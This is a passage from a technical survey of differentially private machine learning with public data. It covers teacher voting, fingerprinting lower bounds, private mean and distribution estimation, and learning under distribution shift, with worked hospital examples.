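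Glyph was a harder test because its 65 million private images were unevenly spread over the symbols and at least a tenth of the labels were wrong. The researchers trained 5,000 neural networks on 13,000 images each, and the student still fell nine percentage points short of ordinary training. In all these experiments, the public inputs came from the same collection as the private ones, which is seldom true of real public data.

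The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) notes that training thousands of models takes a lot of computation. It also describes versions for people who want different amounts of protection. One includes the records of people who accept a larger ε in several teachers' training data, and another gives less weight to the votes of teachers trained on the records of people who want a smaller ε.

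Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas (2026), in *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, attribute PATE's limited use to its privacy analysis, which assumes that one changed record can make a teacher give any answer, whereas replacing one record barely changes the predictions of most real models. They use another guarantee, PAC privacy, which assumes that the training set is a random selection from a known pool. They calibrate the noise to how much the predictions vary across possible training sets, and recalibrate it after each answer to account for what an attacker has learned so far.

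In one experiment, a student trained on 210,000 released labels for public ImageNet images reached 91.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. Each label may reveal at most 2⁻³² units of information about the training set, so together they reveal at most about 0.00005 units. If an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training set and is right with probability p, then roughly 2(p − ½)² ≤ 0.00005, so p is at most about 50.5%, compared with 50% for a blind guess. Differential privacy with ε = 0.02 gives the same limit on this attack. But differential privacy holds for every pair of neighbouring data sets, while PAC privacy holds on average over the random choice of the training set, so the 91.86% accuracy is not a result about differentially private learning.

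Voting is also harder when the models produce something more complex than a label. Two accurate models of a population's blood pressure, for example, almost never give exactly the same distribution, so no single output collects many votes. *Actually, All Learnable Distribution Classes Are Privately Learnable* (Afzali, Ashtiani and colleagues, 2026) solves this with shared randomness. Suppose each model gives a density curve on the interval from 0 to 1. All the models use the same ordered list of random points, drawn from a rectangle that contains all the curves, and each model outputs the horizontal position of the first point under its own curve. If two models differ by at most t in the probability of any event, their outputs differ with probability at most 2t. Most of the models therefore output exactly the same number, and a private vote can release it. The method also works for whole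 synthetic data sets and needs no public data.

### Guarantees for the vote

Neither of the PATE papers proves that the student will be accurate. *Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability*, by Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, proves accuracy for a similar method, which compares the winning label's lead with a noisy threshold. Only votes that fail this test use up the privacy budget. If T votes fail, the number of teachers has to grow only as √T/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

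Few votes are close when the teachers are accurate. If each of k teachers is wrong on at most B of m public inputs, they cast at most kB wrong votes in total. An input on which more than a third of the teachers are wrong accounts for more than k/3 of these votes, so there are fewer than 3B such inputs. On every other input, the correct label leads by at least k/3 votes.

If some rule in the class fits every label, a teacher needs about d/α records for an error of α, so about 3αm of the votes are close. The student needs on the order of d/α² labelled public inputs. Multiplying the number of teachers by the number of records for each gives

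(d/α) · √(αm) = (d/α) · √(d/α) = (d/α)^1.5

private records, up to logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. Ordinary learning needs d/α. The extra factor √(d/α) pays for a learner that runs efficiently whenever the ordinary learner does.

In the agnostic case, the method needs d^1.5/α^2.5 records, and the accuracy guarantee is weaker. If the best rule errs on a share γ of inputs, each teacher errs on at least that share. In the worst case, these errors are concentrated on a share 3γ of the inputs, with a third of the teachers wrong on each one. The guarantee for the released labels therefore allows an error of about 3γ plus a multiple of α. If the best cut-off misclassifies 10% of patients, the guarantee allows an error rate of at least 30%.

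With 2,200 public inputs, teachers that err on 10% of them, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula in the proof requires about 480,000 teachers, while the MNIST and Glyph experiments used 250 and 5,000 respectively.

For some sets of m questions about the same people, any private algorithm needs a number of records that grows like √m, as in the tracing attack on query release. Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta explain that they avoid the factor √m only when the number of close votes is much smaller than m. They also cite the lower bounds for thresholds as a reason to answer queries instead of publishing a rule trained on private records alone. Those bounds do not cover their student, although it is a published rule, because its training inputs are public. The student is still subject to the lower bound of order 1/α on the number of public examples for classes that no private learner can learn.

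Nandi and Bassily (2019), in *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model*, remove the factor of three. They first relabel part of the private records with LabelBoost, so that some rule in the class fits all the new labels, and then hold the vote. For constant ε, answering m queries takes about

(d/α²) · max(1, √m · α^1.5)

records. Up to 1/α³ queries therefore cost almost nothing beyond ordinary agnostic learning. For α = 0.01, that is a million queries.

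They can then answer any number of further queries. The queries are unlabelled inputs from the same population and need no protection in this setting, so once about d/α have arrived, the method uses them as the public sample for the cover algorithm. Setting m = d/α in the formula gives (d/α²) · max(1, √d · α) private records in total, which is close to the ordinary sample size when α is at most about 1/√d. But LabelBoost and the cover algorithm both list every pattern of labels the class allows, so the method is as slow as the cover algorithm for rich classes.

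### Computation without public inputs

*Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (Bun, Cohen and Desai, 2024) constructs, under cryptographic assumptions, a class that an online learner can learn in polynomial time with a polynomial number of mistakes, but that no private learner can learn in polynomial time without public data. The assumptions are roughly those behind methods for scrambling programs so that any two of the same size that compute the same function become indistinguishable.

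Public unlabelled inputs remove the obstacle when some rule fits every label. An efficient online learner that makes few mistakes also gives an efficient ordinary learner. Suppose the ordinary learner needs u labelled examples for an error of α. The hospital can take u public inputs and train each teacher to an error of at most 1/(100u). Each teacher then labels all u inputs correctly with probability about 99%, so nearly all teachers produce the same list of labels. The hospital can therefore hold one noisy vote over entire lists, using on the order of log(1/δ)/ε teachers, and train the ordinary learner on the public inputs with the winning labels. Every step takes polynomial time. If the ordinary learner needs about d/α examples for an error of α, the hospital needs about d²·log(1/δ)/(αε) private records in total, up to logarithmic factors.

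### Noise through public points

In the agnostic case, an ordinary learner has to find the rule with the fewest mistakes, which can be intractable even for a neural network with three nodes. In practice, integer programming solvers and gradient descent often do well anyway. *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data* (Block, Bun and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the difficulty of optimisation from that of privacy. It assumes an optimisation oracle, a subroutine that takes a list of weighted examples and returns the rule in the class with the lowest total loss. A private learner is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each call to the oracle counts as one step.

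Their learner for yes/no rules makes two calls:

1. Give each of m public inputs a label by tossing a coin, and a random weight, the absolute value of a Laplace variable of scale 2m/ε.

2. Mix these made-up examples with the private records, each of which has weight 1. Ask the oracle for the rule whose mistakes have the smallest total weight.

3. Record only this rule's answers on the public inputs. Ask the oracle for a rule in the class that gives those answers, and publish it.

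The hospital can't publish the rule from step 2, because many rules may give the same answers on the public inputs, and the private records influence which of them the oracle returns. The rule from step 3 depends only on the public inputs and the answers, so if the answers are private, the rule is also private by post-processing.

To see that the answers are private, let the weight on each public input be positive if its label is yes and negative if it is no. Suppose the winning rule gives the pattern of answers P. Replacing one private record changes every rule's total by at most 1, so a rival pattern can gain at most 2 on P. Raising the signed weight by 2 wherever P answers yes, and lowering it by 2 wherever P answers no, makes up for this. Any rival differs from P on at least one public input, so it loses at least 2 relative to P, and P still wins. Each signed weight is a Laplace variable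 of scale 2m/ε, so shifting it by 2 changes its density by a factor of at most e^(ε/m), and shifting all m weights changes their joint density by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of P therefore falls by a factor of at most e^ε, which is pure differential privacy.

One can also run the exponential mechanism by adding independent noise to every rule's score, which takes one random number per rule. This method instead uses m random numbers to create noise for all the rules at once, and the oracle does the search. A family of online learning algorithms similarly adds noise to past losses and follows the rule with the lowest noisy loss.

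This algorithm needs a much larger private sample. If there are few public inputs, the published rule can differ from the one in step 2 on much of the population, but if there are many, the made-up examples outweigh the private ones. Balancing these two errors gives the figures in the last two rows of the table below, which compares methods for agnostic learning. The figures omit constants and logarithmic factors, and the third column assumes ε = 1, α = 0.1 and linear rules on ten measurements, so d = 11.

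| Method | Private examples | For d = 11, α = 0.1 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover algorithm | d/α² | 1,100 | scores every pattern |
| Voting and a student | d^1.5/α^2.5 | 11,500 | trains many ordinary models |
| Nandi and Bassily | (d/α²)·max(1, √d·α) | 1,100 | scores every pattern |
| Noise at public inputs, approximate privacy | d²/(εα⁴) | 1.2 million | two oracle calls |
| Noise at public inputs, pure privacy | d²/(εα⁵) | 12 million | two oracle calls |

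The voting method needs far fewer examples than the oracle method, but its error can be several times that of the best rule. The oracle method's error is within α of the best rule's. If some rule fits every label, the oracle method loses this accuracy advantage, and the same formulas give about 1,200 examples for voting and 38,000 for the oracle method with approximate privacy.

Privacy also depends on the oracle working correctly, whereas voting stays private even with badly trained teachers, because each still has only one vote. The privacy proof for the oracle method assumes that the oracle returns the rule with the lowest total, so a heuristic that sometimes fails could weaken the privacy guarantee as well as the accuracy. Block and colleagues point to a general fix by Neel, Roth and Wu, which applies to the purely private versions and reduces accuracy only slightly. Differences between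 public and private inputs do not affect privacy. The accuracy guarantee requires only that no kind of input be more than a fixed number of times as common among private records as among public ones.

The same idea works for models that predict a number, such as a risk score between −1 and 1. The oracle first fits the private records with extra noise at the public inputs, and the learner averages the results of many such runs so that one record has little influence. The learner then adds fresh noise to the average model's predictions on the public inputs and uses the oracle to find the model in the class closest to these noisy values. For a class of VC dimension d and error α, the guarantee requires on the order of d/(ε³α^14) private examples. At α = 0.1, d = 11 and ε = 1, that is about 10^15, which exceeds the world's population. For convex classes, which contain every average of their members,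 a fixed penalty replaces the first round of noise, so the first step needs only one call to the oracle. The dependence on the error also drops to 1/α⁵.

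## Estimating means, optimising convex losses and estimating distributions

A small public sample of inputs removes most of the lower bounds for learning a single rule, but not the bound for publishing a million genetic frequencies, because that bound doesn't come from the difficulty of locating the inputs. A similar bound applies when the hospital fits a model with many parameters.

### The fingerprinting argument

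The simplest case is estimating a mean. A hospital has a record of d numbers for each of n patients, which forms a vector x of length at most 1, and it wants to publish a vector close to the population mean m. Without privacy, it can publish the sample mean, which is typically within 1/√n of m, regardless of d.

A standard private method adds independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sample mean. Replacing one patient moves the sample mean by at most 2/n, so the noise in each coordinate needs a standard deviation of order √log(1/δ)/(nε). Together the d noise terms form a vector √d times as long, which gives an error of order

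1/√n + √(d·log(1/δ))/(nε).

Kamath and Ullman (2020), in *A Primer on Private Statistics*, prove that no private method can do much better. In the hard population they construct, each coordinate has its own bias μ, drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A patient's entry in that coordinate is randomly +1/√d or −1/√d, with average μ/√d. The algorithm knows everything about how the population is distributed except these biases.

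Let M be the published vector and α its typical (root-mean-square) distance from m. Give each patient the score

(M − m) · (x − m),

which is positive if the error in M leans towards that patient's record.

1. The n scores add up to at least 1/3 − α² on average. To see this, take one coordinate, multiply it by √d so that the entries are +1 and −1, and let g(μ) be the average published value when the bias is μ. Differentiating the probability of the data with respect to μ shows that the published value, multiplied by the sum of the entries' deviations from μ, averages g′(μ)·(1 − μ²). If we average over μ and integrate by parts, this becomes the average of 2μ·g(μ), which is at least the average of μ² − (g(μ) − μ)². The first term averages 1/3, and the second is at most the squared error in this coordinate. Adding up the d coordinates and undoing the rescaling gives 1/3 − α².

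2. A person who is not in the data has an average score of 0 and a typical score of at most α/√d. In d dimensions, a random record is nearly perpendicular to any vector chosen without looking at it.

3. Replacing a patient's record with a fresh one before running the algorithm turns that patient into an outsider. Privacy limits how much this can change the distribution of the score. For ε ≤ 1, a patient in the data therefore has an average score of at most 2εα/√d + 8δ.

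4. Adding up step 3 over all patients and comparing it with step 1 gives 1/3 − α² ≤ 2nεα/√d + 8nδ. If δ is below 1/(96n), then either α² is at least 1/6 or α is at least √d/(24nε).

An accurate estimate of the mean must correlate with the records used to compute it, and privacy limits its correlation with each record. With n = 100,000 patients, d = 10^8 numbers per patient and ε = 1, the privacy term √d/(nε) in the error is 0.1, ignoring constants. Without privacy, the error would be about 0.003.

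Bun, Ullman and Vadhan brought this method to differential privacy in *Fingerprinting Codes and the Price of Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013). Fingerprinting codes were invented to trace an illegal copy of a file back to the buyers who made it. Later researchers dropped the codes but kept step 1, which is now called the fingerprinting lemma. The score also gives a tracing attack like the one used to prove the lower bound for query release.

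This proof assumes that everybody knows roughly where the records lie. *Smooth Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Algorithms via Padding-and-Permuting Fingerprinting Codes* (Peter, Tsfadia and Ullman, 2024) drops that assumption. Suppose all records lie within distance r of one another, but nobody knows where, and the hospital will accept an average that is off by λr, with λ ≥ 1. The paper shows that a private algorithm still needs on the order of √d/λ records, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 10,000 for d = 10^8 and λ = 1. These records are again needed to locate the inputs. A single public record removes the requirement, because any record in the group is within r of the average, but this argument does not cover errors much smaller than r.

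### Complete public data and convex losses

Logistic regression and many other methods choose a vector w of d parameters to minimise an average loss over the population. In stochastic convex optimisation, w has length at most 1, and each person's loss is a convex function of w that changes at a rate of at most 1. The excess loss is the average loss of the chosen w minus that of the best w. Without privacy, n records reduce it to order 1/√n for any d. With approximate privacy, the best possible order is 1/√n + √d/(nε), ignoring a factor that depends on δ.

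The lower bound for optimising convex losses follows from the one for estimating means. It uses the loss −w · x, for which the best w points in the direction of the mean. If w has length 1, its excess loss is the length of the mean times half the squared distance between w and the best w. If the mean had length 1, small errors in direction would add very little loss, because the distance is squared. The proof therefore uses a population with a very short mean, about as long as the error that any private estimate of it must have. The estimated direction is then badly wrong, and the excess loss is proportional to the estimation error.

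Now suppose that n_pub of the n records are public and complete, with labels if the problem has them. The hospital has two simple options. It can throw away the private records and train on the public ones, for an excess loss of order 1/√n_pub, or it can treat every record as private. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*, and Ullah, Menart and colleagues (2024), in *Public-data Assisted Private Stochastic Optimization*, prove that no cleverer combination can improve on the better option by more than constant or logarithmic factors. The optimal excess loss is of order

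min{1/√n_pub, 1/√n + √d/(nε)}.

Ullah and colleagues' proof splits the scores into two groups. Step 3 still limits the scores of the private records, but it says nothing about the public ones, because the algorithm may copy them. The total of the public scores is the product of M − m with the sum of the public records' deviations from the mean. That sum has a typical length of at most √n_pub, so the total is at most about α·√n_pub. All the scores together must come to about 1/3, so

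α · (√n_pub + 2nε/√d)

has to be at least a constant. If the first term in the brackets is larger, α is at least of order 1/√n_pub; otherwise it is at least of order √d/(nε). (Lowy and colleagues' proof for means assumes that the algorithm treats all coordinates alike, an assumption that Ullah and colleagues avoid.)

In the example with 100,000 records and d = 10^8, the two options perform equally well at n²ε²/d = 100 public records. With fewer, the public records hardly matter. With 1,000, training on the public records alone gives an error of about 0.03, which the 99,000 private records can reduce by at most a constant factor.

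Improvements by a constant factor can still be useful. Lowy and colleagues estimate a mean by giving private records less weight than public ones, which lets them add less noise. With 100 public records in the example, the public mean and the noisy private mean each have an error of about 0.1, ignoring constants. Averaging these two independent estimates reduces the error to about 0.07, and the gain is largest when the two errors are equal. Lowy and colleagues also use the estimator for the gradients in each training step. On CIFAR-10, this reduced test error by 8 to 9% for logistic regression and by up to 18.9% for a deep network, compared with the two simple options.

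Under pure privacy the private term is d/(nε) instead of √d/(nε). Ullah and colleagues show that once d is at least of order nε, the best possible excess loss is of order 1/√n_pub, so the private records improve it by at most a constant factor. Lowy and colleagues had already shown that the public records are useless when d is below nε/n_pub. Ullah and colleagues left the range in between open.

These are worst-case results over all populations and all convex losses. Lowy and colleagues point to earlier work in which the gradients lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. In that setting, public data can reveal the subspace, and the dependence on d disappears. Public pretraining can also outperform both simple options on particular problems.

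### Unlabelled public inputs for linear predictors

The hospital can't train on public records alone if they have no labels, but these records can still remove the dependence on d. Ullah and colleagues prove this for generalised linear models, such as logistic regression. In these models, a person's loss depends only on their label and the number w · x, where x is their input. Both w and x have length at most 1.

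Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Take the subspace that the u public inputs span. It has at most u dimensions.

2. Project every private input onto this subspace, and run an ordinary private optimiser, such as gradient descent with noise, on the projected records.

3. Publish the resulting w as a vector in the original d dimensions.

The optimiser now works in at most u dimensions, so its privacy cost is of order √u/(nε) instead of √d/(nε).

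Restricting the search to the subspace can also add error. Let w be the best predictor and w′ its projection onto the subspace. They give the same value on every public input, because the projection removes only the part of w perpendicular to those inputs. For predictors of bounded length, agreement on u random inputs means that predictions on a typical new patient differ by only about 1/√u, up to logarithmic factors. The same reasoning justifies the cover algorithm, but here the candidates form a whole subspace, which an optimiser can search efficiently.

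The two costs balance when u is about nε, at about 1/√(nε) each. The excess loss is then of order

1/√n + 1/√(nε),

with no d in it. For 100,000 private records, d = 10^8 and ε = 1, and again ignoring constants:

| What the hospital has | Excess loss |
|---|---|
| Private records only | 0.1 |
| Private records and 100,000 unlabelled public inputs | 0.006 |
| The same records without any privacy requirement | 0.003 |

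With 1,000 public inputs the excess loss would be about 0.03, the same as with 1,000 complete public records. In this range, labels on the public records improve the loss by at most constant and logarithmic factors, because the private records can supply the labels.

More public inputs could reduce the 0.006 by at most a constant factor, because Ullah and colleagues prove a lower bound of the same order even for private learners that know the input distribution exactly. When d is much larger than nε, any algorithm that reaches this rate needs at least on the order of nε/log(1/δ) public inputs.

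This is consistent with the fingerprinting bound, which also applies to generalised linear models, because the loss in that bound's hard population does not involve labels. The best w depends only on the mean of the inputs, so anyone who knew the input distribution would know it. Once the inputs are public, the algorithm has to protect only the link between inputs and labels, which is much easier.

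Earlier work showed that a learner can also avoid the dependence on d without public data if it may publish a vector w of any length. The bounds here hold for learners that must keep w within length 1, much as the packing bound for point functions holds only for learners that publish a point function.

Ullah and colleagues extend the result to real-valued predictors in general. They measure a class by its fat-shattering dimension, a counterpart of the VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of inputs at which the predictors can go above or below chosen levels, by at least α, in every combination. For linear predictors of length at most 1, it is of order 1/α² in any number of dimensions d. These predictors can therefore be learned without privacy even if d is infinite, but no private learner that must choose from the class succeeds once d is of order (nε)², or 10^10 in the example.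 The gap resembles the one for thresholds, and a version of the cover algorithm for real-valued predictors closes it.

This second method works for non-convex losses and for neural networks whose weights have bounded size, and it satisfies pure privacy. But it has to score every predictor in the cover, and its excess loss is larger, of order 1/√n + 1/(nε)^(1/3), or about 0.02 in the example.

### Normal distributions and a few public records

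The hospital may want to publish a whole distribution instead of a rule or a mean. The usual measure of error is total variation distance, the largest difference between the true and the published probability of any event. Suppose that patients' readings on a new blood test follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15 and an unknown average. Under pure privacy, the hospital has to state in advance a range that contains the average, and the number of records it needs grows with the logarithm of the range's width. A packing argument shows that this is unavoidable.

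One public reading is enough to replace the range, because the true average lies within 45 of it with probability 99.7%. The hospital can therefore clip every private reading to within 120 of the public one and publish the mean of the clipped readings with Laplace noise of scale 240/(nε). For 10,000 patients and ε = 0.1, the scale is 0.24, however large the average is.

Bie, Kamath and Singhal (2022), in *Private Estimation with Public Data*, prove the general version. In d dimensions, the spread in each direction may also be unknown, and d + 1 public records are enough to replace all prior bounds on location and scale. With fewer, the sample has no spread at all in some direction. The hospital shifts and stretches the private records so that the public sample has mean 0 and equal spread in every direction. The private records then satisfy bounds that the hospital can state in advance, and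 it can run an existing private method on them and undo the transformation afterwards. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of private records is of order

d²/α² + d²/(αε).

For d = 10, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, the two terms are 10,000 and 1,000, and the public sample has eleven records. The method still works if the public records come from a rather different normal distribution.

The first term is the number of samples needed to learn without privacy. The second remains because of fingerprinting lower bounds. *New Lower Bounds for Private Estimation and a Generalized Fingerprinting Lemma* (2022) gives lower bounds for estimating a covariance matrix that nearly match the known private methods. So a few public records are enough to find the location and scale, but there must still be enough private records to estimate the d² numbers in the matrix.

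The same transformation is useful in regression. *Differentially Private Truncation of Unbounded Data via Public Second Moments* (Cao, Bi and Zhang, 2026) requires only a public table of the average products of the coordinates, which an institution may be able to release when it can't release records. After the transformation, nearly all the private records lie within a radius of order √(d·(1 + log n)), which the hospital can compute without looking at those records. *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (Cao and Zhang, 2025) applies the transformation to ordinary linear regression, but also uses public values of the outcome. In both cases the radius, and therefore the noise, still grows with √d.

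Populations that mix several groups need a larger public sample, because some public records must come from each group. For k well-separated normal groups, the smallest of which makes up a share s of the population, Bie and colleagues use on the order of log(k/β)/s public records to find the groups' rough positions. With d times as many, they can separate the groups using public data alone and need the private records only to estimate each group's distribution.

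### Lists of distributions from public samples

For other families of distributions, sample compression takes the place of the d + 1 records. A family has a compression scheme if a large enough sample from any of its distributions very likely contains a few records from which a fixed procedure, perhaps with a few extra bits, can closely approximate that distribution. For a normal distribution on the line, two records are enough, one near the mean plus one standard deviation and the other near the mean minus one standard deviation. Their midpoint is close to the mean, and half their difference is close to the standard deviation.

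The person who chooses the two readings has to know the distribution, but a private learner can consider every pair instead. From 120 public readings it can form 7,140 pairs, each giving a candidate distribution, and at least one candidate is very likely good. It then uses the private records to choose from this list, as in the cover algorithm. The natural logarithm of the list's length is only 8.9. In 2023, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues connected compression schemes with learnability from public and private records, with pure privacy for the private ones.

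### Every learnable family is privately learnable

Under approximate privacy, learning a distribution never requires public records. Afzali and colleagues proved in 2026 that if a family of distributions is learnable to any desired accuracy from finitely many samples, it is also learnable with approximate differential privacy, as Ashtiani had conjectured in 2022. Two of the authors first proved the result for countable sets of inputs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal Gemini model found a similar algorithm.

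This doesn't hold for rules, since thresholds on the real line are learnable but not privately learnable. It doesn't hold for pure privacy either. If we know that everyone in a population has the same gene variant, one record is enough to learn the population, but the packing proof shows that a learner with pure privacy needs a number of records that grows with the logarithm of the number of possible variants. With approximate privacy, a noisy vote among groups of records is enough.

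For richer families, Afzali and colleagues use their method of shared random numbers, known as coupling, to have each group generate a synthetic data set of ℓ records from its estimate. If two estimates are at total variation distance t, their synthetic data sets differ with probability at most about 2ℓt, so the groups must estimate the distribution with error well below 1/ℓ for the vote to succeed. Running the ordinary learner on the released data set gives the final estimate, which is private by post-processing.

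The method needs more records than ordinary learning because each group must reach a smaller error. If the ordinary learner needs 1/α² records for an error of α, the synthetic data set must have ℓ = 1/α² records. Each group must then reach an error of about α², which takes 1/α⁴ records. For α = 0.1, that is 10,000 records per group instead of 100, ignoring constants. The number of groups is of order log(1/δ)/ε, and repeating the procedure to make failure unlikely adds a factor of log(1/β).

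The extra accuracy also explains why the theorem doesn't contradict an earlier result with nearly the opposite title. In 2024, Bun, Kamath, Mouzakis and Singhal constructed a family that is learnable to a certain constant error, but not privately learnable to the same error. Even without privacy, their family is not learnable to arbitrarily small error, so the coupling method doesn't apply, because no learner can give each group an estimate much more accurate than the target. Afzali and colleagues use the standard definition, which requires learnability to arbitrarily small error.

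They also explain why their proof doesn't extend to learning rules from labelled records. Two groups with accurate estimates of a distribution can generate the same data. A learned rule describes the labels but not the distribution of the inputs, so a group that has learned only a rule can't generate inputs from it.

### Synthetic inputs in place of public ones

Combining this theorem with the cover algorithm gives a further result about rules, though this is an inference and not a theorem in Afzali and colleagues' paper. If the hospital knows that its input distribution belongs to some learnable family, it can use the coupling method to generate u synthetic inputs from some of its private records. It can then run the cover algorithm with these as the public sample and the remaining records as the private sample. The private semi-supervised learner also used synthetic inputs in this way,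 but the number of records it needed to generate them grew with input length.

Each patient's record is used in only one of the two steps, so the whole procedure satisfies approximate privacy with the same ε and δ as each step. If the synthetic sample is within total variation distance γ of a true random sample, the probability of failure rises by at most γ. So every class of finite VC dimension is privately learnable, without public data, on any learnable family of input distributions.

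The same conclusion already held for cut-offs when the readings follow a normal distribution. The inference extends it to other cases, such as readings spread evenly over an unknown interval of the real line. Rounding to a fixed grid would not be enough there, because the interval may be arbitrarily narrow. The inference also implies that if cut-offs have no private learner on some family of input distributions, that family can't be learnable even without privacy. The family of all distributions on the real line is an example.

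The drawback is the number of records required. With u = 185 synthetic inputs, as many as the public readings in the earlier example, and γ = 0.05, the theorem requires each group to estimate the distribution to within about 0.000004. For evenly spread readings, this takes about a million patients per group. The records behind the synthetic inputs don't need labels, but no hospital has that many, even unlabelled.

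The hospital also has to choose a family that contains the distribution of the readings. Otherwise, the synthetic inputs may lie far from the patients' readings and the published rule can be very inaccurate, though the privacy guarantee still holds.

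## Public data from a different distribution, and public pretraining

Most guarantees for public inputs assume that those inputs come from the same distribution as the private ones. A hospital's public survey may not meet this condition, because the people who volunteer for it may be younger and healthier than the patients, which would make high blood pressure readings rarer in the survey. A mismatch can't weaken the privacy guarantee, which holds for every public sample, but it can make the published rule less accurate.

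### Covers under a bounded shift

Suppose the hospital uses the survey to build a list that is an α-cover for the survey's population. For every cut-off, the list then contains a substitute that disagrees with it on at most an α share of that population. If no set of readings is more than K times as common among the patients as in the survey's population, the two disagree on at most a Kα share of the patients, so the list is a Kα-cover for the patients.

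To bring this back down to α, the hospital needs an α/K-cover, which takes somewhat more than K times as many public inputs. The number of private examples grows much more slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the list's length. In the earlier example with ε = 1, 120 public readings gave a 0.1-cover and 156 private records were enough to choose from it. With K = 3, the same calculation gives 422 public readings and 181 private records.

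Since only the private records decide which cut-off wins, it doesn't matter whether blood pressure predicts heart attacks equally well in both populations.

The list can fail on inputs that the survey never contains. Suppose the survey enrolled only people with readings below 140, while 40% of patients have higher ones. All cut-offs above 140 agree on every public reading, so the list needs only one of them, and the algorithm picks it without any information about patients with higher readings. If it picks 200 and the best cut-off is 160, every patient with a reading between 160 and 200 may get the wrong prediction. Enrolling more people with readings below 140 doesn't help.

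The same obstacle applies to other algorithms. In the dilution proof by Alon, Bassily and Moran, a share p of the private records are real, and the public sample contains only dummies. A learner is in the same position when a survey, even an unlimited one, misses a share p of the patients. If the learner had excess error α on the whole population, it would yield a fully private learner with error α/p on the missing part. No private learner can guarantee an error of 1/16 for cut-offs on the real line, so α must be more than p/16, which is 2.5% when p = 0.4.

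### Generalised smoothness

A fixed bound K is more than a learner needs. In *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin use a weaker condition on the family of distributions that the private inputs might come from. The family is generalised smooth if there are a single reference distribution μ₀ and a function ρ, with ρ(t) shrinking to 0 as t does, such that every distribution μ in the family and every set A of inputs satisfy

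μ(A) ≤ ρ(μ₀(A)).

So a set that is rare enough under the reference is rare under every member of the family. The bounded-ratio condition is the case ρ(t) = Kt.

The ratio is unbounded when, for example, the population has density 1/(2√x) on the interval from 0 to 1 and the reference is uniform there. Any set of length t holds at most a √t share of the population, so ρ(t) = √t, and a 0.01-cover for the reference is a 0.1-cover for the population. For thresholds, about 1,650 public inputs from the reference are enough to build the cover.

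In general, let r be the largest share for which ρ(r) ≤ α. An r-cover for the reference is then an α-cover for every member of the family at once, and the exponential mechanism can choose from it with pure differential privacy. For a class of VC dimension d, the number of private examples is of order

(d·log(1/α) + log(1/β))/α² + d·log(1/r)/(αε).

The shift enters only through log(1/r).

A hospital needs no public data if it can specify a reference distribution on its own. Suppose it knows that readings lie between 0 and 300 and that no interval of length t holds more than a share t of the patients. Even a population spread evenly between 140 and 141 meets this condition. The 1,500 cut-offs spaced 0.2 units apart then form a 0.1-cover for every such population, and 207 private records are enough to choose one of them.

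The condition is also necessary for families that contain all mixtures of their members. Blanchard and colleagues show that such a family is generalised smooth if thresholds under every ordering of the inputs are privately learnable on the whole family, to any accuracy. They also give an equivalent test. For every share t, there must be a limit on how many non-overlapping regions can each hold a share t of the population under some member of the family. If there is no limit, the regions can act as infinitely many points on a line, where thresholds have no private learner.

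Whether the family includes mixtures matters. Normal distributions with a standard deviation of 15 and any average fail the test, because the average could be anywhere. Yet cut-offs are privately learnable on this family, because no single population in it is scattered over many distant places, as a mixture could be.

### Complete public records from a shifted population

With complete public records, a learner can estimate the answer from them alone. If both populations are the same and the goal is to estimate a mean, combining public and private records improves on the better of the two simple options by at most a constant or logarithmic factor. One might hope for a larger improvement when the public sample is huge but comes from a slightly different population, because the public records alone would give the wrong answer and the private records might only have to correct it.

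Setlur, Thaker and Ullman (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Public-Private Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that this does not work. In their first setting, each private record consists of d measurements from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the public records come from the same distribution with its mean moved by a distance of at most τ. The goal is an estimate within α of the private mean. Up to constants:

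- If τ is smaller than α, the hospital needs either d/α² public records, which are enough by themselves, or d/(αε) + d/α² records in total, which are enough to solve the problem if it treats them all as private.
- If τ is larger than α, it needs d/(αε) + d/α² private records, however many public ones it has.

For d = 100, α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, 400 public records are enough if the shift is below 0.5. If the shift is larger, the hospital needs 2,400 private records. A shift of 0.5 spread evenly over 100 measurements would be hard to notice, because it moves each average by only 0.05 standard deviations.

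The proof adapts the fingerprinting argument. Setlur and colleagues draw the shift between the public and private means from an isotropic normal distribution, with length about τ. Unlimited public data determines the public mean exactly but leaves the private mean uncertain by about τ. If τ exceeds α, the learner still has to estimate all d coordinates of the shift from private records, and it needs about as many as it would without public data.

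The same result holds for linear regression, where the label is a weighted sum of d normally distributed measurements plus noise. Here τ is the distance between the weights in the two populations, and α² is the allowed excess squared error. The measurements have the same distribution in both populations, so a change in the weights is enough to make the public records useless.

A method that uses public records only to propose candidates can tolerate a larger difference between the public and private distributions. In *Private Distribution Learning with Public Data* (2023), Ben-David, Bie and colleagues extend their sample compression method to public records from a different distribution, aiming for an error close to that of the best approximation within the family. This does not conflict with the lower bounds, because the private sample is large enough for the estimation.

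### A shared subspace

Public records can still help if the two populations share some structure. Suppose the weights for many prediction tasks all lie in the same k-dimensional subspace of the d measurements. Public records from other tasks can then reveal the subspace, even if their labels have nothing to do with heart attacks. *On the Benefits of Public Representations for Private Transfer Learning*, by Thaker, Setlur and colleagues, analyses private regression in this setting.

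If the subspace is known exactly, the regression has k unknown weights instead of d. For d = 1,000, k = 10 and α = ε = 0.1, the number of records given by the formula for private regression falls from 200,000 to 2,000, ignoring constants. The random shift in Setlur and colleagues' proof has no preferred direction, so there is no small subspace to learn from the public records.

Errors in the subspace limit the learner's accuracy. If the subspace is tilted away from the true one by an angle whose sine is γ, a weight vector of length 1 can be up to a distance γ from it. A learner that stays inside the subspace can't remove this error, however many private records it has. Thaker and colleagues also prove a lower bound that depends on γ for such two-stage methods.

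### Pretraining and noisy gradients

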